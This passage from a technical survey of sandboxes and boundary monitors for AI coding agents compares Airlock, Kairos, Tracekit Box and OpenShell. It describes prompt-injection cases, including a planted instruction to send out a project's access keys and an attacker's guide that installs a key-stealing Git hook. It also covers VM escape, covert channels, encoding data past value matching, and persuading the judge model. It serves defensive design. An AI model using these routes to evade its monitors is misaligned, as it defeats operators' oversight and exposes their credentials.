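In all of these designs, anyone who controls the host controls the supervisor, the program that contains the enforcement core. Abdollahi and colleagues cite reports of agents escaping from both containers and virtual machines, so they designed Airlock on the assumption that the agent has taken over its entire virtual machine, including the kernel, and has the host's help.

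Airlock uses confidential VMs. The hardware protects their memory and processor state from the host. In Arm's version, the Confidential Compute Architecture, the host still decides how much memory a VM gets and when it runs. A small piece of trusted firmware, the Realm Management Monitor, controls which memory the VM can reach. AMD and Intel sell processors with similar features.

Cloud customers use confidential VMs to protect their data from a dishonest host. Running an agent and its supervisor in the same confidential VM does not help contain the agent, because the agent can attack the supervisor from inside. Airlock puts them in separate confidential VMs and connects the two.

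1. The host provides memory for both VMs and starts them. The firmware takes a hash of each VM's initial state, which covers its kernel and start-up parameters.
2. Each VM's kernel submits a policy to the firmware. The policy names the other VM by its hash, and both policies mark the agent's VM as restricted, which means that it may not share memory with the host. The agent's VM has its policy among its start-up parameters, so its hash covers the policy too. The supervisor's VM gets its policy from the user after starting. (Nobody could compute two hashes that each depended on the other.)
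3. The firmware checks that the policies agree on the two hashes, on the region of memory the VMs will share and on the restriction. It also checks that the hashes match the ones it took itself.
4. The firmware makes the shared region available to these two VMs only. It removes any memory that the agent's VM was sharing with the host and refuses all further sharing.
5. Two virtual devices start up over the shared region, one for files and one for sockets. The agent's VM has no other usable disk or network.
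6. The supervisor's VM asks a small launcher in the agent's VM to start the agent in a container, and the supervisor then connects to the broker beside it. The supervisor and the component that contacts the launcher only make connections outward. They accept none from the agent's VM.

The agent runs unmodified on what appears to be an ordinary Linux machine. The supervisor's VM provides the agent's whole filesystem, including the root directory. When the test program opens a source file, the call goes to the kernel of the agent's VM, whose file driver puts a request into the shared region. A file server in the supervisor's VM reads the request, checks it with the policy engine, and opens the file with its own system call if the policy allows it. The host takes no part in the exchange between the two VMs.

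The VMs also need a way to signal each other that a request is waiting. The host normally relays such signals, so it could forge or delay them. Abdollahi and colleagues added a firmware call that lets one VM interrupt the other directly, if both VMs' policies allow that particular signal. The host still controls when each VM runs. With the current generation of Arm interrupt controllers, it can also detect that some signal is on its way, and hiding this requires the next generation, GICv5.

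#### What an outsider can check

Attestation lets someone who has no access to the machine check this arrangement. The firmware adds a hash of the accepted policy to the measurements of the supervisor's VM. On request, it produces a signed token with these measurements and a challenge value, which prevents anyone from passing off an old token as new. From the token, the outsider can establish four things:

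- which software the supervisor's VM started with
- which VM the agent is running in
- that only these two VMs share the memory region
- that the agent's VM cannot share memory with the host.

Abdollahi and colleagues give the example of a booking website that accepts a request only after checking that it comes from an agent confined in this way. The website must know in advance which hashes to expect, and someone must have examined the software behind them. The token identifies that software as it was at the start. It does not rule out faults in the software or an attack that later changed the running system, and it gives no information about the agent's intentions.

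#### What Airlock trusts and leaves out

Besides the processor and the firmware, Airlock still relies on the Linux kernel in the supervisor's VM. That kernel is more exposed than it has to be, because the socket device by default hands its queues to a component inside it. This was faster on the test board than using a separate program. But the agent can fill those queues with anything, so a fault in the component could let the agent take control of the kernel. gVisor's developers cite vhost, the family of kernel components this one belongs to, as an example of device code that can be more complex than a system call.

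Abdollahi and colleagues do not guarantee protection against physical attacks on the machine, failures of the hardware's or firmware's own guarantees, or harm that the agent does through services it has permission to use. They also exclude denial of service, which they could hardly prevent because the host can stop running either VM at any time.

Some covert channels between the agent and a cooperating host remain. The host still has to handle the agent VM's accesses to certain emulated device registers, and the VM could encode data in the values or timing of those accesses. It could also signal through contention for shared hardware. Confidential VMs also do not protect data on disk. A host could restore an old copy of the supervisor's disk without being detected unless the operator adds another layer to detect this, and Abdollahi and colleagues have so far only prototyped such a layer.

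If the agent finds a network path that the designers overlooked, Airlock still protects the user's real credentials, which exist only in the supervisor's VM. The agent could send out any data it had, but it could not read the credentials.

The main weakness in the evidence is that Airlock has not been tested on a processor with Arm's confidential computing features. Abdollahi and colleagues could not buy one, so they used an emulator to check that Airlock works and measured its speed on a development board that imitates the protection in software. Their security analysis explains why each attack should fail on real hardware, but this is untested. Versions for Intel and AMD do not exist yet. An Intel version would need changes to Intel's own firmware module, and Abdollahi and colleagues expect an AMD version to be harder still.

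### Where the supervisor sits

The choice of boundary also determines how far an attacker can get after completely taking over the agent's environment. In the virtual-machine cases below, that environment includes the VM's kernel.

| Where the supervisor runs | What the attacker reaches | What still stands in the way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the agent's process | The policy, the credentials and the log | Nothing |
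| In another process of the same VM | The same, because the attacker controls the kernel that kept the processes apart | Nothing inside the VM |
| On the host, outside the agent's VM | The channels the host offers | The VM boundary and the supervisor's handling of requests |
| In a separate confidential VM | The two devices that the supervisor's VM serves | The supervisor VM's handling of requests, the firmware and the processor |

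Dobrin and Chmiel's objection to checks inside the agent's framework applies to the first row, where the agent's code can replace the supervisor's. A separate process is better, but only while the kernel is not compromised. The same is true when OpenShell runs the agent and the supervisor in two containers on one machine, because the containers share a kernel and a fault in it exposes both.

Perot and Chen give a practical reason for moving the supervisor out of the agent's sandbox. Assistants such as OpenClaw can repair and reconfigure themselves, which requires something close to administrator rights over their own software. An operator who wants that feature has to let the agent change everything in its sandbox, so the policy and the credentials can only be safe outside it.

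Kairos and Tracekit Box run the supervisor on the host, which takes the agent's own kernel out of the TCB but puts everything the operator relies on in one place. An attacker who gets through the VM boundary may reach the policy, the credentials, the log and any other agents' machines on that host. In Tracekit Box, the attacker may also reach the signer, which has to run on the same host in the current version. Ghosh recommends running the signer under a separate user account and adding a witness on another machine. The separate account protects the signing key from the user's other programs, but not from an attacker who controls the host's kernel.

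With Airlock's placement, an attacker who controls both the agent's VM and the host still cannot read or change the supervisor's memory. Abdollahi and colleagues think the supervisor could also run on the data processing unit, a separate processor on the network card. It would then have its own hardware, but the designers would still have to ensure that the agent's machine had no path around the card. Nvidia promotes such a design under the name Sentry.

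An operator who owns the host and doesn't have to prove to anyone else how the agent is confined gets most of the benefit from running the agent in a microVM with the supervisor outside it. The second protected VM is worth the added complexity when someone else owns the host, when an outsider wants that proof, or when the operator expects the agent to be capable of breaking out of a virtual machine.

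## The checkpoint for files, network traffic and credentials

If the isolation boundary had no openings, the repair job could not fetch its package, call its model or return its changes. Designers therefore leave a few channels open and put the enforcement core at the outer end of each. This position lets the core cover everything the agent does to the outside world, but limits its information about the agent's purposes.

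### Tool calls and boundary operations

An agent's framework gives the model a list of tools, such as "edit file" and "run command". A tool call is the model's request to use one of them with particular arguments, and many products check these requests before carrying them out. Suppose the operator of the repair job has forbidden changes to the project's release script, release.sh. If the agent calls the editing tool, the check receives the file's name and can block the edit. If the agent runs a shell command that rewrites the file, the check receives the command's text and must determine what the shell will do with it. If the agent writes a short program and runs it, the check may receive only the program's name, because the program can construct the target file's name while it runs.

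All of these attempts end in a write to release.sh. A monitor at the boundary receives that write and needs no information about what led to it. Hempel and colleagues built Kairos around this fact. They point out that defenses in the framework cover only the tools an agent declares. One such defense, FORGE, does not cover direct network connections or the effects of shell commands. An extension of FORGE treats the scripts that agents write for themselves as impossible to model in advance.

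Many framework checks also require changes to the framework. An operator can't make those changes to a closed-source agent, and after each update of any agent, someone has to confirm that the check still covers everything. A boundary monitor doesn't depend on the agent's internals, so updates to them don't change its coverage.

Anthropic makes a similar distinction for Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command that it recognizes as deleting the working directory or another critical path. The guide calls this "a permission gate, not a sandbox" and refers readers to the filesystem controls for limiting where the agent can write.

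The boundary has a disadvantage that Hempel and colleagues call the semantic gap. A banking tool might receive the call "pay 50 euros to this account", and an operator could easily write a rule about permitted recipients. At the boundary, the same payment is a web request to the bank's address, with the amount and the recipient somewhere in its content. A boundary rule can refer to a path or destination and to the values an operation carries, but not to the role of each argument, so an operator can write only some of the tool-check rules there. Hempel and colleagues therefore see the two kinds of check as complementary. An operator can use tool checks for rules about meaning and rely on the boundary for coverage.

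### What an event contains

Kairos describes everything that crosses the boundary as a sequence of events, each with five parts:

e = (ch, dir, op, obj, v)

- ch is the channel, which is file, net (the network) or ctrl (the terminal through which the task arrives and the answer returns).
- dir is the direction, in or out.
- op is the operation, such as writing or deleting a file or sending a request.
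- obj is the outside source or target, which is a path, a network destination or the user who gave the task.
- v is the content.

In step 4 of the repair job, the agent edits two files. If one of them is dates.py, the edit arrives as

(file, out, write, project/dates.py, the new text)

The event is the same whether the agent used its editing tool, a shell command or a script.

In step 2, the request for the package goes out on the net channel with the registry as its object, and the package and its documentation come back as an incoming event. Kairos can't undo a planted instruction's influence on the model, but it records what the agent had received by each point, and its rules for releasing later effects can use that record.

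Many of the agent's actions produce no event. On the file channel, Kairos covers only the project directory. It treats the rest of the virtual machine's filesystem as part of the agent, including temporary files, installed tools and the agent's credentials. A program on the host carries out every file operation on the project, and a firewall rule redirects all outgoing traffic to a proxy, a program that makes network requests on another program's behalf. The proxy decrypts this traffic. Programs in the virtual machine accept this because the machine's image contains the proxy's certificate authority, which certifies the identity of servers.

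### The repair job in Tracekit Box

Ghosh, who developed Tracekit Box, describes its first release, version 0. Its microVM has no network card, so everything the repair job needs from outside must go through the program on the host. That program requests a decision from the signer on each command from the host, each connection and each changed file.

The developer starts the agent from the host with a single command. Before the virtual machine runs it, the signer receives the full command line, the working directory, the environment variables and any input known in advance. Tracekit Box quotes the line so that the signer's parser and the shell identify the same program. It also refuses variables that could make the program load other code, because the code that runs could then differ from what was approved. This is the only command in the repair job that needs a decision. The agent's own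 commands, including the test in step 1, run inside the virtual machine without one.

#### Fetching the package

In step 2, the package installer sends its request to a small forwarder in the virtual machine, which passes it to a proxy on the host. If the operator has allowlisted the registry, the following happens.

1. The host looks up the registry's network address. It does this once, and the agent takes no part in it.
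2. The proxy checks the address. It refuses private networks, the host's own addresses and the metadata services of cloud providers, whatever the allowlist contains.
3. The signer decides on the connection and records its decision.
4. The proxy connects to the address it has just checked. It does not look the name up again, because the name might by then lead somewhere else.
5. The proxy reads the unencrypted opening of the encrypted connection and forwards it only if the server name there matches the name the installer asked for.

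The order is different for a name that is not on the allowlist. The signer decides first, and then a person at the host has up to two minutes to approve the connection. The host looks up the name only after both have approved, because the lookup itself sends the name, and anything the agent has encoded in it, to the servers responsible for that domain.

If the agent followed the planted instruction to send out the project's access keys, its request would wait for a person's approval and fail if nobody answered. An inattentive person could still approve it. Tracekit Box reduces this risk a little by allowing at most 16 pending requests and 30 new ones a minute.

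Even a short session produces many of these decisions. Ghosh published a demonstration in which a person tried out the system by hand. Its record contains seven commands and 39 connections.

#### Using a credential without holding it

The agent needs a key to call its model in step 3. The developer gives the real key to the program on the host and binds it to exact host names and to one header, a labeled field at the start of a web request. Inside the virtual machine, the agent finds a placeholder made up of a fixed prefix, the credential's name and 32 random-looking characters. The agent's ordinary client software sends the placeholder as if it were the key. The proxy checks the request's host name and header, replaces the placeholder with the real key and sends the request on.

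If the placeholder appears in any other field, or in a readable request to another host, the proxy blocks the request and records the attempt. A server might repeat the key in its reply, so the proxy also searches replies from the bound hosts for the key in several encodings and overwrites any copies it finds. Abdollahi and colleagues mention the same risk for Airlock, which uses fake credentials in a similar way. They suggest reducing it with credentials that are useless if copied, such as tokens bound to one client.

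The proxy has to decrypt an encrypted request to replace the key in it. Tracekit Box creates a separate certificate authority for each virtual machine and limits the authority to hosts with a bound credential, so that nobody can use it to impersonate other sites.

Before the job starts, Tracekit Box also searches the project for the keys the developer has registered and stops if it finds one. It misses any key that someone typed into a source file but never registered, so that key enters the virtual machine with the rest of the code.

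A placeholder prevents the agent from stealing a key, but not from misusing it. An agent with a placeholder for a GitHub token can do anything on GitHub that the real token permits, which is the confused deputy problem again, so the operator still has to request a token with narrow permissions.

Kairos leaves the agent's credentials inside the virtual machine, so a compromised agent can read them. Kairos can only stop them from leaving, and only if it detects them. Keeping the real credentials outside the virtual machine is safer, because the operator doesn't have to trust any judgment about what the agent sends.

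#### Returning the changes

The agent's edits stay in the virtual machine until the agent stops. A helper in the virtual machine then compares the project with its original state and produces a patch, a text file that lists the changes. The host saves the patch, and the developer can read it before applying it to the real project.

Tracekit Box applies the patch in several steps, most of which ensure that the signer decides on exactly what ends up on the disk. It parses the patch strictly and confirms that Git would read it the same way. It then builds the new files in a temporary location, with the developer's Git settings switched off so that no program named in them runs on the agent's text. For each file, the signer receives the path, the permissions and a hash of the new content, and makes a separate decision. Before writing the files, Tracekit Box confirms that nobody has changed the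 project in the meantime.

If the signer refuses either of the two files in the repair job, neither reaches the project. Once writing begins, however, it cannot be undone. If the disk fails after the first file, Tracekit Box reports which file it has written but does not restore the old version.

Some files also need the developer's explicit consent, including the instructions for automated builds, Git's settings, credential files and files that configure the next agent run. A change to one of these can cause programs to run later outside the virtual machine, even if the developer never runs the repaired code.

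### How closely each system follows the files

Tracekit Box looks at the files once, at the end. Kairos and Airlock follow them during the job, though not to the same extent.

| System | Files covered | When the check takes place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kairos | The project directory | At each operation during the job |
| Tracekit Box | The project directory | Once per changed file, when someone applies the patch |
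| Airlock | The whole filesystem of the agent's virtual machine | At each request that reaches the file server |

Suppose the agent first writes a wrong fix, sees the test fail again and corrects it. Kairos receives both versions as events, while Tracekit Box receives only the corrected one. Tracekit Box's record is therefore shorter and easier to review, but it omits the intermediate attempts. Tracekit Box also cannot record which project files the agent read, because it copies the whole project into the virtual machine before the job starts.

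Airlock covers the most files, but it does not receive every access. The kernel in the agent's virtual machine keeps copies of file contents in memory, so a repeated read may never reach the file server, and several small writes can arrive as one. The policy engine decides on a file's permissions when the agent opens it and reuses that decision until the file is closed. Saltzer and Schroeder advised suspicion of remembered decisions. A policy change would not affect a file the agent already has open, which matters if an operator tries to withdraw a permission during a job.

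### OpenShell's broker and supervisor

Tracekit Box depends on each program in the virtual machine using the forwarder. Most tools use it if they find the standard proxy settings, but Anthropic warns that some ignore these settings and try to connect directly. In a virtual machine with no network card, such a program fails. That is safe, but the developer has to find out why the job doesn't work.

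OpenShell avoids this difficulty by catching connections at the system call. Abdollahi and colleagues describe four components. The user creates agents and supplies policies and credentials through a gateway. Each agent runs in a sandbox with a broker, an unprivileged process that starts the agent as its child. A supervisor outside the sandbox makes the decisions. A compute driver sets up the sandbox and the supervisor in separate environments, such as two containers, and blocks every network path from the sandbox except the one to the supervisor.

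When the package installer in step 2 tries to open a connection, a seccomp filter interrupts the call, and the broker forwards it to the supervisor, which checks the request against the network policy. If the policy allows it, the supervisor opens the real connection, adds any credential for that connection and relays the data. This is transparent to the installer, which needs no proxy settings.

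Like OpenShell's broker, Kairos's firewall rule helps ordinary programs reach the checkpoint. Neither has to resist an attack, as long as the sandbox has no other route out.

OpenShell handles files differently from network traffic. The broker restricts the agent with Landlock rules, which the kernel enforces inside the sandbox, so file access never involves a request to the supervisor. NVIDIA notes that operators can change the network policy while the agent runs, but must create a new sandbox to change the file rules. Airlock adds a file monitor outside the sandbox partly for this reason. The monitor's rules also apply to the broker and every other process in the agent's virtual machine, unlike the Landlock rules.

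Published accounts differ on where the supervisor runs. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*, as it stood in May 2026, says the supervisor runs inside every sandbox and calls it the local security boundary. Abdollahi and colleagues, who used version 0.1.2, say it runs outside. The design may have changed between the two descriptions, so an operator should check where the supervisor runs in the installed version.

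Accounts also differ on whether OpenShell keeps credentials away from the agent. Ghosh's comparison of agent sandboxes lists it among those that do not. But NVIDIA's documentation describes a proxy that substitutes credentials, and Abdollahi and colleagues write that the supervisor injects them, so Ghosh's entry appears to be wrong or out of date.

### One channel or several

A designer could send everything through a single channel. Anthropic's hardened container comes close, since it mounts the project read-only and its only way out is a socket to a proxy. An agent confined like this has to return its work over the network, for instance by sending it to a Git server. Kairos, Tracekit Box and Airlock instead have two or three channels, each for a different kind of traffic.

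Completeness is easier to check with a single channel, because a reviewer only has to confirm that there is one opening and that the core handles everything that arrives there. Each additional channel is another place where a designer can forget a check, but two or three channels add little work for the reviewer. Abdollahi and colleagues argue that a file device and a socket device are enough for Airlock, because all communication with the outside takes one of those two forms within their threat model.

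Supporting too few kinds of channel can also cause problems. Tracekit Box does not yet support SSH, a common way to reach remote machines, or any UDP traffic. A developer whose job needs either one might add a separate path that no one checks.

Parsing is easier with several channels, because each can have a narrow format. The host and the helper in Tracekit Box exchange commands and patches as messages with a one-byte type, a length and at most 1 MiB of content. The port for web traffic has to accept ordinary requests, encrypted connections and a few other protocols, and the proxy behind it had six of the nine faults that Ghosh's fuzz tests found. If files and commands also traveled through that port, the same parser would have to recognize them too, and could apply the wrong rules if it misidentified a message.

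Separate channels also make the record easier to read. For step 5 of the repair job, Tracekit Box records decisions on two named files. If the agent sent its work to a Git server through a general proxy, the record would show a connection to that server. A proxy that decrypted the connection could also store the compressed data, but a reviewer would have to unpack it to see which files had changed.

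Anthropic describes adding a channel for Git to a general design. The operator gives the agent a tool that forwards Git commands to a service outside the boundary, and the service adds the credentials and contacts the server. Because the service receives a Git operation instead of an encrypted stream, nobody has to decrypt anything. But the channel only covers Git, and the operator has to write and maintain another piece of trusted code.

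With several channels, the order of events across them can get lost. An auditor may be unable to tell from separate file and network logs whether the agent read a private file before or after it contacted a new address. Kairos puts the events of all channels into one sequence in the order they occurred.

Two or three specific channels seem better for a coding agent because they greatly improve readability and make completeness only slightly harder to check. This judgment rests on reasoning about the designs, since none of these projects has compared the two approaches in an experiment.

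### The connection to the model

Step 3 also sends network traffic, but this traffic is unusual because the agent cannot continue without it and each request contains much of what the agent has gathered so far, including the developer's code. A rule against sending private code to outsiders would block nearly all of these requests.

Kairos avoids this conflict by treating the provider as part of the agent and letting all the provider's traffic through. The proxy's log of the decrypted traffic is an auditor's only source for the text the model received and the commands it proposed. But Kairos offers no protection if data leaks from the provider, and the log holds every private file the agent has sent to its model, so the operator has to guard it carefully.

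Tracekit Box requires a decision for the agent's connection to its model, as it does for any other connection. It then records the host, path, status and size of each request that its proxy reads, but not the content. An auditor can therefore see how often the agent called its model, but not the prompts or responses.

Airlock handles model calls like any other connection. The supervisor checks the destination, replaces the fake key and records the connection. In Abdollahi and colleagues' trials with everyday agent tasks, the agent opened an average of 14.6 new encrypted connections per task, most of them for model calls. Much of a connection log may therefore be of little use to an auditor.

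Other designs route model calls separately from other traffic. NVIDIA lists these calls as a separate layer of protection in OpenShell, which can redirect them to services that the operator controls. Anthropic offers a setting that sends only model requests, unencrypted, to the operator's proxy, which can then read them without a substitute certificate, add the key and forward them. *Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) sketches a proxy that passes every prompt and response through a set of classifiers, which so far includes only a detector for injected instructions. Winninger describes this as a work in progress and has not evaluated the classifiers. As with a language model judge, an operator should let the classifiers refuse requests but not permit any.

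An operator who expects to investigate incidents has good reason to log the content of model calls, as Kairos does. Connection metadata may be enough if the operator only has to limit where the agent can send data.

### What the checkpoint cannot see

**Computation inside the sandbox.** If the agent in Tracekit Box writes a script that runs a hundred commands, the record shows only the command that started the agent and whatever crossed the boundary. A monitor inside the virtual machine could report more, but an agent that controls the machine could stop it or feed it false information. Ghosh plans to add such a monitor anyway and compare its reports with the host's record to find contradictions.

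The checkpoint also cannot mediate what the agent's code does after it leaves the virtual machine. The repaired program will later run on the developer's computer or a build server, possibly with more permissions than the agent had. Ghosh's example for GitHub limits this danger by dividing the work into three jobs. The agent works in the first, where its model key stays outside the virtual machine. The second runs the changed code and holds no credentials. The third can write to the repository but does not run any code from it.

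Anthropic warns that an agent can send data to any domain on the proxy's allowlist. Tracekit Box likewise restricts which hosts the agent can contact but not what it sends them. Some permitted hosts also forward requests. For example, a public Go package service fetches code from whatever address a package name contains, so data sent to it can travel further. The only remedy Ghosh offers is a shorter allowlist. Inspecting the content may catch obvious cases, but a request that contains private code can be legitimate or harmful depending on why the agent sends it.

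By default, Tracekit Box decrypts only connections to hosts with a bound credential. For other encrypted connections, it can identify the host, port and server name. The operator can have it decrypt all permitted connections, but programs that accept only one particular certificate then stop working. Kairos decrypts everything, so its proxy handles all the agent's secrets in readable form. Even full decryption can miss data that the agent encrypts or rephrases before sending.

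**Covert channels.** An agent can also convey information without putting it in a message. In 1973, the computer scientist Butler Lampson described covert channels, which are paths not intended for communication, such as a program's effect on the load of a shared computer. In the repair job, the agent's choice of a permitted package or the time between two requests could carry information to an observer who knows what to look for. Each request would pass the core's checks and be logged correctly. Permitting fewer destinations and sharing less hardware reduces the number of covert channels, but some will remain as long as the agent can choose anything that an outsider can observe.

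## Deciding what may pass

The checkpoint ensures that every effect is subject to a decision about whether it may pass, but it doesn't make that decision. Using fixed rules takes the fewest resources, so it helps to know how many of these decisions they can handle.

### Fixed rules

An operator could write the rules for the repair job in a few lines: allow reads and writes under the project, refuse writes to release.sh, allow GET requests (which fetch data) to the package registry, allow the usual traffic with the model's provider, and refuse everything else. These rules refer to paths, destinations and methods, which the core can read from each event. The same event always gets the same answer, whatever the installation notes contain, and a reviewer can check the rules without running the agent.

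Fixed rules work much less well when a decision depends on intent. Zou and colleagues point out that an injected instruction inside a tool's reply is well-formed data, so it breaks no rule about system calls. A file write whose content comes from a poisoned note looks like any other file write. Narrower permissions only partly solve this. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) examines grants that each authorize one specific call, and reports that they provide no way to inspect sensitive content sent as an ordinary argument to a permitted destination. Strict grants can also block legitimate variations in a call's parameters.

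A rule can also depend on what happened earlier. For example, an operator might forbid all network requests after the agent has read a private file. Long before anyone built AI agents, computer scientists worked out what such rules can achieve.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when its next step would break the policy. He proved that such a monitor can only enforce safety properties, which are policies of the form "this bad thing never happens". If a run σ violates a safety property P, the violation happens at a definite point, and nothing the program does later can repair it:

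¬P(σ) ⇒ there is a finite beginning σ′ of σ such that ¬P(τ) for every run τ that begins with σ′

Access control is a safety property because a program cannot undo a forbidden access. Schneider's example, "no Send after FileRead", is also a safety property, and a monitor for it needs only two states. The monitor starts in "no file read", moves to "file read" at the first read, and stops the program if it tries to send anything in the second state.

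A monitor cannot exactly enforce the policy "the agent reveals nothing about the private file", because it is not a safety property. Whether a message reveals something about the file depends on what the program would have sent if the file had been different, and a monitor observes only the actual run. It can enforce a stricter policy, such as "no Send after FileRead", which rules out leaks along with much else. In the repair job, that policy would stop the agent at its first model call after it opened a source file.

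Schneider also showed that several such monitors running together enforce all of their policies, and that making one monitor's policy stricter never stops another from enforcing its own. An operator can therefore safely add a language model judge that can only refuse requests.

A monitor becomes more powerful if it can do more than stop the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, compare four kinds:

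- A truncation automaton can only stop the program.
- A suppression automaton can also drop single actions and let the program continue.
- An insertion automaton can stop the program or add actions of its own.
- An edit automaton can do all of these, so it can hold an action back and perform it later.

Suppose the operator wants both of the two file edits in step 4 or neither, because the first alone breaks the project and the second repairs it. A monitor that can only stop the agent has to forbid the first edit, because the agent might never make the second. An edit automaton holds the first edit back and lets the agent continue as if it had gone through. If the second edit arrives, the automaton performs both; otherwise the project stays as it was.

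Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, prove that edit automata can enforce strictly more than safety properties, including policies of this all-or-nothing kind, known in databases as transactions. They require a monitor to be sound, meaning that what the outside world observes always obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that the monitor preserves the meaning of runs that already obey the policy. Transparency rules out a monitor that blocks everything, which would be sound but useless.

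A monitor can't hold back every action while it decides whether to allow it. For example, it can't simulate sending an email, let the program read the reply and then decide whether to send the email, because the recipient can't reply before receiving it. Because edit automata observe only one run, they also can't determine exactly whether information leaks.

### Labels and the decision function in Kairos

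Hempel and colleagues apply this idea to agents. After an agent proposes an effect, Kairos can delay its decision as long as the effect isn't yet irreversible, so it can wait for more evidence in cases its policy doesn't settle.

The policy gives each value two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, depending on the value's source. The confidentiality label shows how sensitive the value is, on a scale from public to critical. When values are combined, the result takes the more cautious label of each kind, so trusted plus untrusted gives untrusted, and public plus sensitive gives sensitive.

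The operator lists the trusted sources, the places that hold sensitive data, and the clearance of each outside party, which is the most sensitive level of data it may receive. The operator also chooses whether the user's task counts as trusted. Everything not on these lists is treated as untrusted and public.

For each effect eᵢ, the monitor then uses:

- Tᵢ₋₁, the values received so far from trusted sources, including those in the policy itself
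- Sᵢ₋₁, the sensitive values received so far
- G(eᵢ), the steering values, which determine what the effect does or where it goes (a web address, for example, or a shell command)
- ℓ(eᵢ), the highest sensitivity among the values of Sᵢ₋₁ that occur anywhere in the effect
- clr(obj(eᵢ)), the clearance of the effect's target.

The decision function δ has three outcomes:

| Outcome | Condition |
| --- | --- |
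| REFUSE | A rule of the policy forbids eᵢ |
| RELEASE | No rule forbids it, every value in G(eᵢ) derives from Tᵢ₋₁, and ℓ(eᵢ) is no higher than clr(obj(eᵢ)) |
| DEFER | Anything else |

Only the steering values have to be trusted, because much legitimate work involves passing on untrusted text. For instance, a summary of an email has to contain some of what the email's author wrote.

In the repair job, suppose the policy names the package registry and clears it for public data. Kairos then releases the request for the package. If the agent follows the planted instruction and tries to send the project's access keys to the address in the installation notes, that request fails both checks, because the address comes from an untrusted source and the keys are too sensitive to send there. Kairos defers the request, or refuses it if the operator has written a rule against sending keys.

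#### Matching values

These checks need to know where a value came from, but Kairos can't follow a value through the agent's model. It compares what goes out with what came in. A value x counts as trusted if it equals some trusted value t after the monitor converts both to lower case and removes the spaces:

D(x, T) ⇔ there is a t in T with norm(x) = norm(t)

Kairos deliberately uses a looser test for sensitive data. It splits the content of sensitive sources into tokens and checks whether any of them occurs anywhere in the effect, for example a key inside a web address. This is because Kairos may release a secret it fails to recognize, whereas if it misses a trusted value, it only defers a harmless effect, which causes some delay.

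The agent can't add to the trusted values through its own output. A file the agent writes inherits the labels of everything the agent read before writing it, so the agent can't make an untrusted value trusted by saving it and reading it back.

Matching still fails in several ways. Kairos can't distinguish an attacker's value from an identical trusted one. For example, an attacker could tell the agent to delete a file that the developer named in the task, and the path would count as trusted. Matching also fails if the agent rewrites or encodes a value, so authorization in Kairos assumes that the agent doesn't disguise data. A label attached to a file's path is lost if the agent moves the data elsewhere before reading it.

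Better matching also wouldn't remove the need for someone to review the code. If the path is the only value that steers a file write, the text of the edit doesn't have to be trusted, so a planted line of code in dates.py would pass as long as the developer had named dates.py in the task.

Kairos could avoid relying on matches by giving every effect the labels of everything the agent has read, but it would have to defer nearly every effect once the agent had read an untrusted web page. Systems that track labels inside the agent can be more precise, but they require changes to the agent and often have a milder form of the same problem. Hempel and colleagues give the example of an agent that isn't allowed to append the summary of a downloaded paper to a local file, even though that is its task.

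### Holding an effect while the agent continues

How Kairos holds an effect depends on its target.

**File changes.** Kairos puts an overlay filesystem over the project, so the agent's writes and deletions go to a separate upper layer. When the agent reads the project, its edits appear to have taken effect, but Kairos can later merge the upper layer into the project or discard it.

When a request would change something, the proxy holds it and gives the agent a stand-in reply. The proxy sends the request only after the release.

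When a request fetches something, the agent needs the content to continue, and a stand-in would be useless. Kairos must decide whether to allow the request before sending it, so the agent waits. The email and its reply in Ligatti and colleagues' work are an example.

Kairos sorts requests by their HTTP method and assumes that the agent needs the real answer only to GET requests. This rule is rough because some web services use other methods for searches, and an agent that gets a stand-in reply to a search may continue without any results.

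After the first deferral, later steps may depend on something that hasn't happened. Kairos therefore groups the held effect and those that follow into a speculative scope, and releases or discards them together. The current version can keep only one scope open, and must settle it when another effect needs holding, when a state-changing request or content derived from a stand-in reply is about to leave, or when the task ends.

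Discarding a scope restores the files but not the agent's memory. The model's input may still contain a reply to a request that was never sent. Kairos can't edit that input in an agent it treats as a closed box, so it sends the agent a notice with a list of the withheld effects and an instruction to continue with the rest of the task.

#### A hook suggested by an outside guide

Hempel and colleagues illustrate deferral with a pre-commit hook, a script that Git runs whenever someone commits changes. An agent is setting up a repository for a user, Alice, and reads a guide written by an attacker, Eve.

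1. The guide arrives as an incoming event from an untrusted source.
2. The agent writes the hook that the guide recommends. No rule forbids hooks, but the policy can't trace this one to a trusted source, so Kairos defers the write and keeps it in the upper layer.
3. The agent continues and makes a commit. Git runs the hook inside the virtual machine.
4. Kairos receives an outgoing request that contains Alice's private key, and the policy refuses it.
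5. The judge gets the held write together with the refused request and discards the hook.

Many projects use hooks legitimately, so a monitor that had to decide at step 2 would either break ordinary setups or leave Eve's hook in the repository. Waiting does little harm, because the write hasn't reached the real repository yet.

Kairos's decision function refuses an effect outright only if a rule forbids it, so the example assumes a rule against sending the key. It also assumes that the hook misbehaves during the job, so that deferring the decision gives the judge more evidence. If the hook did nothing suspicious until Alice used the repository herself, deferral would give the judge no evidence beyond the script and its origin.

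### The judge of deferred effects

Hempel and colleagues call the judge a decision oracle. It can be a person, another policy engine or a language model. In their tests, it is a language model that has no tools and is separate from the agent's model. It receives the user's task, the policy, the deferred effects, the events that led to them, and the untrusted text they build on. For each deferred effect, it returns a decision and a justification. If the model fails or its answer is unreadable, Kairos blocks the effect.

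Kairos describes a value's origin in a phrase such as "supplied by read_file:bill.txt, not by the user's message" instead of calling the value untrusted, because language models tend to take that word as a verdict.

The judge can release only effects that the policy deferred. It can't override a refusal or open a path around the monitor. An attacker who replaced the judge with their own program could release every deferred effect, but each would still have to go through the monitor and wait for a release. The confinement guarantees would still hold, so the judge can stay outside the TCB for confinement.

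The operator has to rely on the judge for authorization. A strict monitor would refuse every effect the policy can't settle, and the judge exists to release some of them. A wrong release can send a secret to someone who shouldn't have it. The damage a bad judge can do depends on the operator's refusal rules. If there are none, the judge can release any effect that fails the policy's checks.

The judge reads text the attacker may have written, so the attacker can try to persuade it, as Hempel and colleagues acknowledge. In their test with an adaptive attacker, the attacks that still worked against Kairos used tasks that give a document authority, such as a request to do whatever an email asks. The judge then treated the document's instructions as the user's wishes. An attacker who knows the judge's model and the form of its input could probably do better than the one they tested.

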